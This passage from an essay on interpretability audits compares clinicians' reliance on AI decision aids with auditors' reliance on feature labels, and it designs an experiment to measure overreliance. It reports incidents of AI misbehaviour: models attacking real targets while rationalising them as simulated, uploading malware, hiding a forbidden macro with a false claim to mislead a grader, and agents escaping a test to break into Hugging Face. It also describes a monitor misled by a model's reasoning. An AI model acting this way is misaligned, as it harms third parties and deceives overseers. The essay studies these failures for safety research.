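- **Cause:** The claim that the feature makes the model lie has no support so far. The model invents a refund in 15 of 20 ordinary replies, 14 of 20 with the feature switched off, and 14 of 20 with an unrelated feature switched off.

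A final line contains a warning that the feature did not activate on 19 of 20 calm lies, so a lack of activation is not evidence of honesty, and that nobody has tested the feature in languages other than English.

The new card takes longer to read. If it takes five minutes instead of one, reviewing 300 features will take 25 hours instead of five. An audit team could keep the ordinary card for browsing and require the longer one for any feature that supports a finding. The longer card lets the auditor of the refund conversation report that feature 4127 responded to the customer's accusation and that the cause of the false refund is still unknown. With the ordinary card, the auditor might have written that a deception feature showed that the model was lying.

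## How far does the clinical evidence apply to audits of AI models?

Much of the case for the longer "deception" card comes from experiments on clinicians, and auditors work under different conditions. Some of these differences probably make wrong labels harder to catch, but auditors can also check their conclusions in ways doctors can't.

### Why auditors may be easier to mislead

A doctor who doubts a diagnosis can often order a scan or a biopsy, and the patient's later progress provides more evidence. An auditor has no equivalent test for what a model believes, such as whether it knew that the refund hadn't gone out.

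Auditors also rarely get feedback. Participants in the nurse-dominant study learned at once when the AI had been wrong, but an auditor who wrongly reports that a model was lying may never find out. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that AI companies don't make structured claims about risk that anyone could cleanly verify or falsify. A model might do well on a company's alignment tests only because training taught it to do well on them. Medicine differs only in degree, because a doctor who refers a patient elsewhere may not hear the outcome either. The drug experiment also showed that people can miss a false label even when they get feedback.

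Auditors also rarely know how often their tools are wrong. The Swedish researchers calculated that the ECG machines in their study were wrong for 9% of the patients they flagged. Most feature labels have no known error rate, and the 38% failure rate for Delphi's labels on one small model is a poor guide to whether the label on feature 4127 is right. The *Technical primer* (2026) from the British government's AI Security Institute describes many monitoring techniques as new and their limits as poorly understood.

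An auditor who doesn't know how often labels are wrong can't tell whether a check is worth making. If a 10-minute check exposes half of the wrong labels, and believing a wrong label wastes an hour, the check saves time only if more than a third of labels are wrong.

### What auditors can do that clinicians can't

Auditors usually know that their tools are fallible. In a September 2026 assessment of cyberattacks by its own models, Anthropic warned that NLAs can confabulate and called some of its interpretability results inconclusive on their own. But knowing that some outputs are wrong isn't enough to identify them, and training in how to evaluate AI didn't protect the physicians in Pakistan from flawed advice.

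Auditors may also have more time than clinicians, because they have no patient whose condition could worsen while they work. But incidents create deadlines, especially now that developers use interpretability to help explain them to the public, as Lindsey describes. For example, Anthropic assessed security exercises in which Claude models had access to the real internet by mistake. In July, the company had reported that the models seemed to attack real targets because they believed the targets were simulated. It later concluded that the models' reasoning had been biased towards that belief. Anthropic admitted that it should not have made such strong claims based only on what Claude said it believed, and said that its wish to disclose the incidents quickly had limited the first analysis.

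Their greatest advantage is that they can often rerun a model under changed conditions. In one of the incidents, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose name was nearly identical to that of its fictional target. Perhaps it didn't realise that the company was real, or perhaps it thought the exercise allowed the attack. The researchers replayed parts of the transcript with different information added:

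| Added information | Replays in which the model acted against the company |
|---|---|
| None | 69% |
| A registration record showing that the business was years old | 67% |
| A notice on the company's system that access was not permitted | 23% |
| A message to the model prohibiting access | 0% |

These figures include replays in which the model only read the company's pages or data. Evidence that the company was real made almost no difference, but evidence about permission made a large difference, which supports the second explanation. Doctors can't run this kind of test, because they can't treat the same patient four times and change one fact each time.

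Replays can also show that an outcome was lucky. An internal research model stopped attacking a system after it recognised the name of a real company, but when the researchers replayed that moment, it stopped within 10 actions in only 5.5% of runs.

Rerunning has limits. Anthropic's replays started partway through each incident, so the model may have just continued what it was already doing. Sometimes the model isn't available. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) discusses an investigation of AI agents that escaped from a test at OpenAI and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Investigators from METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, spent six days on site and worked mainly from about 1,300 transcripts. They could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI told them its own researchers couldn't either.

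A rerun can also change the belief an auditor wants to study. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, built simulated versions of a UK AISI test in which Claude Mythos 5 had tried to attack real people. The model again gave invalid reasons for concluding that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. But the targets in a replication really are simulated, so it is hard to know how far the results apply to the original incident.

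### Are labels only leads?

The comparison with clinicians may be wrong at a more basic level, because a decision aid gives the clinician a diagnosis to accept or reject, while an interpretability tool gives the auditor a lead to investigate. A careful auditor tests that lead before reporting anything, so a wrong label wastes time but doesn't produce a wrong verdict.

If one label in 10 leads to a real problem and each label takes 10 minutes to test, an auditor will find a real problem every 100 minutes on average. That could be an excellent use of the auditor's time, even though 90% of the leads are useless. On this view, experiments that count how often people agree with a wrong output measure the wrong thing, and a dashboard that hides labels only slows the search.

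Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest working this way, using NLAs to generate hypotheses and other methods to test them. They did so in their audit of Claude Opus 4.6. Early versions of the model sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one conversation, the NLA's explanations mentioned Russian before the user's first obvious cue, the word "vodka". The researchers replaced "vodka" with "champagne", and the model still answered in Russian.

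They then examined five transcripts, each with a different language. The explanations mentioned the reply's language well before the model used it, and hardly ever mentioned other foreign languages. The researchers suspected the cause was faulty training examples in which the prompt had been translated into English but the reply had not. They later found such examples in the training data.

This is good corroboration because the training data doesn't depend on the NLA being right. A stricter test would be to retrain the model without the faulty examples. If the explanations had been wrong, the team would probably have lost only the time spent looking.

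The objection is therefore sound when somebody tests the lead, but published audits also include findings with weaker support. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe a case in which Claude Mythos Preview was told not to use macros, a kind of programming shortcut. It used one anyway and added a line to its code to claim that it hadn't. Anyone can see the false line, but only the NLA's explanations described it as a trick to mislead a grader. The researchers followed up with their experiment on rewards for even numbers, but it used Opus 4.6, so it doesn't test the claim about Mythos Preview's motive.

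The September assessment includes a finding that remains uncertain. In one incident, Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to a public library while repeatedly writing that its surroundings were simulated. For 44 of the 234 actions where it mentioned a simulation (19%), NLA explanations indicated that the environment was real. In 103 of 2,430 answers to follow-up questions (4%), the explanations consistently described the model as rationalising. Anthropic notes that the second result could be innocent, because the model was writing an argument that its situation was simulated, and an NLA that merely described the text might call it a justification.

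For the internal research model, the researchers added a comparison. They found signs of rationalisation in 10 of 210 replies in which the model said it would not attack a real target but carried on with its task. They found no reliable sign in replies where it accepted that the target was real and stopped. This is less decisive than it sounds if the second group was small. The model carried on in 210 of the 225 replies in which it said it would not attack a real target. If the other 15 were the comparison group, the chance of finding no signal in any of them, even at the same underlying rate, would be

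$$\left(1-\frac{10}{210}\right)^{15} \approx 48\%$$

Anthropic consistently calls this evidence weak, but the interpretability results are rated orange for both models in a colour-coded summary of the incidents, one step below the most worrying colour. A hurried reader could give them more weight than the researchers did, much as a wrong computer reading influenced the residents' treatment recommendations in the ECG experiment.

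Auditors can test only the hypotheses they think of. The agents in AuditBench could all have asked about animals, but those that read the summaries found the animal-related behaviour less often. A test must also be able to show that the label is wrong, and selective tests often can't.

Automated monitors often have to judge a transcript without running any experiments. Anthropic tested one of its monitors, a language model that reviews transcripts after the event, on the Mythos 5 incident. The monitor flagged about 1% of the actions when it could read the written reasoning of the model under review, and about 50% when the researchers removed only that reasoning. Both versions of the transcript contained evidence against the model's explanation that nothing was real, but the monitor apparently relied on that explanation when it was included.

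This closely resembles the clinical results, although the explanation came from the audited model rather than an interpretability tool. But removing explanations isn't a general solution. With the internal research model, the monitor caught the incident only because the model had noticed the harm and written about it.

The clinical evidence therefore seems most relevant to findings that nobody tests and to decisions about what to test. It is a poor guide to audits in which someone reruns the model and could find that the first explanation was wrong.

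### The missing experiment

To find out how often human auditors accept wrong labels, researchers could give them models with planted behaviours and falsify some of the dashboard's labels. They would randomly assign each auditor to the ordinary card or the longer one. Anthropic planted behaviour in a similar way when it tested its auditing methods on models trained to sabotage it openly. Some models should have no planted behaviour, so that researchers can also measure how often auditors raise false alarms.

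The false labels have to be plausible, because auditors would too easily reject a label taken at random from another feature. Real mistakes from automated labelling would work better, such as "deception" for a feature that responds to quarrels. The researchers can establish which labels are false by checking when each feature fires, and they can check each auditor's final report against the planted behaviours.

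Both groups should have access to the same texts and test results. Otherwise, the group with the longer card could do better because it had more evidence, not because of how the card presented it. The ordinary card would keep the contrary examples behind a link, while the longer card would show them beside the label. The researchers should tell everyone that some labels are wrong, but not how many, and give no feedback during the audit, because real auditors seldom get any.

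A third group could see the texts with no label and write their own descriptions. If many of them also wrote "deception" for the quarrel feature, some of the apparent overreliance on the label would be a mistake that people make even without it. Most of the clinical experiments with planted errors lacked this comparison.

The researchers would measure five outcomes:

- False labels accepted: the share of false labels that auditors mark as correct.
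- True labels rejected: the share of true labels that auditors mark as wrong.
- Behaviours missed: the share of planted behaviours that don't appear in the final report.
- Calibration: based on the confidence that auditors state for each judgement.
- Time: the minutes spent on each label and on the whole audit.

The researchers need to report both of the first two outcomes, since general distrust would improve one and worsen the other.

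### How many auditors would it take?

Suppose that auditors accept 40% of false labels with the ordinary card, which is within the range found in clinical experiments, and that the longer card lowers this to 25%. With the usual 5% significance threshold and an 80% chance of detecting the difference, the number of independent judgements needed in each group is

$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,[\,0.40(1-0.40)+0.25(1-0.25)\,]}{(0.40-0.25)^2} \approx 150$$

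The 1.96 comes from the significance threshold and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection, known as the study's power.

If each auditor judges 10 false labels, 15 auditors per group would provide 150 judgements, but these wouldn't be independent. A trusting auditor will accept many of the labels and a suspicious one will accept few. The intraclass correlation, $\rho$, is the share of the variation that comes from such differences between auditors. With $m$ judgements per auditor, the required number of judgements grows by a factor called the design effect:

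$$1+(m-1)\rho = 1+9\times 0.1 = 1.9$$

The experiment would then need 285 judgements per group, or 29 auditors. That makes 58 for the two cards and 87 with the group that sees no labels. Nobody knows the right value of $\rho$ for auditors, and it makes a large difference to the number needed per group:

| False labels per auditor | $\rho = 0.05$ | $\rho = 0.1$ | $\rho = 0.3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 36 | 42 | 66 |
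| 10 | 22 | 29 | 56 |
| 20 | 15 | 22 | 51 |

If auditors differ a lot, giving each of them more labels hardly helps. The researchers could estimate $\rho$ in a small pilot before recruiting everyone. They should also draw each auditor's false labels from a large pool, because a result based on the same 10 labels might not apply to other labels.

An experiment of this size could fail to detect that the longer card makes auditors reject more true labels. If each auditor also judged 20 true labels and the same correlation applied, an experiment with 29 auditors per group would have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in rejected true labels from 15% to about 26%. It would probably miss a rise from 15% to 20%, although each auditor would then reject one more true label for every 1.5 false ones avoided.

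A study with 29 auditors per group would be even less informative about missed behaviours. If each auditor examined one model with a planted behaviour, the study could reliably detect only a very large improvement, such as a fall in the miss rate from 50% to about 17%. Detecting a fall from 50% to 35% would take about 167 auditors per group. Recruiting that many specialists may be unrealistic, since the closest existing study of people using SAE features to investigate a model's mistakes had eight participants.

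AI agents could help researchers decide which designs are worth testing on people, but they couldn't replace the human experiment. Alternatively, each auditor could use both cards, on different models and in random order. This would require fewer auditors, but those who used the longer card first might keep looking for contrary examples after switching to the ordinary one, which would make the cards' effects look more similar than they are.
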